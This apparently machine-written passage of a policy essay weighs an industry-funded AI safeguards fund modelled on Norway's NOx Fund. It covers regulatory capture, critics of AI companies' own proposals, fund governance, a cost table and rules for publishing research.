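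*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether capture by AI companies is the main danger. It argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that many other interest groups would try to influence a central AI regulator. The second point is a good reason not to assume that a government body would be neutral. But the past behaviour of software companies is weak evidence of how AI companies would treat a fund that spared its members a large tax. Norwegian firms lobbied for their exemption as soon as the government proposed the NOx tax.

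### The dispute over the companies' own proposals

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Critics on the left and the right accused the companies of trying to write their own rules.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf does not trust Anthropic to decide how the industry should slow down, because it is ahead in that competition and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In a related newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison between bank supervisors and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Banks obey their supervisors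 because the government can punish them, while METR has no such power. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Conservative critics compared the companies to a cartel. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate US airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects to suspending competition law so that AI companies can act together. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said a company that wants to slow down does not need the government's permission.

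Sacks is right about the law but does not answer the companies' argument. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't, so it may sincerely want a rule that binds them all. Shipowners were also free to buy SCR before Norway taxed NOx, but an owner who did paid more than competitors and got nothing in return. But the need for a common rule does not show that the companies should write it, or that the rule requires an exemption from competition law.

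In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a plan that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". That charge is harder to sustain against the power to block training, because the government could use it against Anthropic too. This power also partly addresses Karpf's objection that outside monitors have no penalties behind them. The plan could still favour large companies if small ones could not afford the required assessments.

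A company's self-interest is thus a reason to examine its proposal closely, but it does not prove the proposal is bad. Who would make the decisions afterwards, and whether the rule could hurt the company that proposed it, matter more. An industry-run fund does worse on both points than a regulator with power over training, because the developers would control the money and most of it would come back to them.

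### Design choices and their costs

The legislature, not the developers, should set the fund's target and the date when it becomes stricter. Norway's ministry had a right to reopen negotiations, but officials can choose not to use such a right. A fixed schedule is less flexible, which is a serious drawback in a field where a test may be out of date within a year. To reduce this problem, the law could fix how much outside testing each developer must undergo and let a regulator update the tests.

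*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a similar division of labour, in which the government would decide what regulation should achieve and private regulators would develop ways to achieve it. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and the proposal would give industry expertise a large role. If developers could choose between several private regulators, they might prefer the most lenient, so the government would have to check what the regulators achieved and close down any that did poor work.

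Developers' employees should not vote on grants, but the fund could still use their knowledge. Following INPO's model, people from one developer could help inspect another, while permanent staff decided the grade. Some developers might refuse to admit a rival's engineers, because the inspectors would see valuable secrets. The fund could instead hire former employees, but many own shares in their old company or may want to return. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave the fund short of people who understand the newest models.

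The regulator should also choose the auditors, and the fund should pay them. Norway's Fund spends about 2% of its fees on administration, but AI audits would probably cost more because each safeguard is different. The fund should set aside money for research that developers would not choose to fund, such as studies of dependence on chatbots. A public research agency could award these grants without asking the developers.

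The invented fund from the earlier example shows what this would cost. Six developers pay it $600 million a year, and it covers 75% of the price of approved safeguards. Suppose it spends 5% of its income on independent auditors and staff, and a quarter on outside research:

| Million dollars a year | No protections | Auditors and staff | Auditors, staff and outside research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors and staff | 0 | 30 | 30 |
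| Outside research | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Grants to developers | 600 | 570 | 420 |
| Safeguards these grants support | 800 | 760 | 560 |

With both protections, the developers' grants would support $240 million less in safeguards, which is a loss if the safeguards are good. But the developers would still have a strong reason to join, because they would pay $740 million in fees and their own share of the safeguards instead of a $2.4 billion levy. A state that offers such a large exemption can therefore insist on independent control.

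Scientists with grants from the fund should have a right to publish their results, including results that embarrass a payer. The tobacco council promised this freedom too, so the fund should also publish a list of the proposals it rejects, with its reasons. Applicants who did not want to reveal an idea could ask the fund to delay listing their proposal. Results that describe a security weakness should wait until the developer has fixed it, but for no more than 90 days, so that a developer could not block publication by never declaring the problem fixed. This deadline carries the risk that some weaknesses would become public too early.

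New developers should be able to join on the same terms as the founders. Otherwise the fund could protect its members from competition, as the Civil Aeronautics Board protected the airlines. The levy could exempt companies below a certain amount of computing power, so small firms would not need to join. This would cost little revenue if a few developers used most of the chips, but other laws would have to deal with the risk that a small firm might build something dangerous.

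The fund should not commission studies of what would happen if the state ended the exemption. The government could commission them and charge the fund. Officials would have to obtain confidential cost figures from the developers, which would be harder than it was for Norway's Fund to collect such figures from its own members. Officials should also order regular audits of the grants, including any links between recipients and the people who approved the grants. Menon's evaluation left out this part of the Norwegian scheme.

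Finally, the exemption should expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it. The state could then correct a weak target without having to prove that anyone broke the rules. However, short periods discourage slow projects. Grieg and colleagues found this in Norway, especially under the first agreement, because the Fund had to show results before each deadline. An AI fund could protect long research projects by setting aside each project's whole grant at the start, so that the scientists would be paid even if the exemption lapsed.
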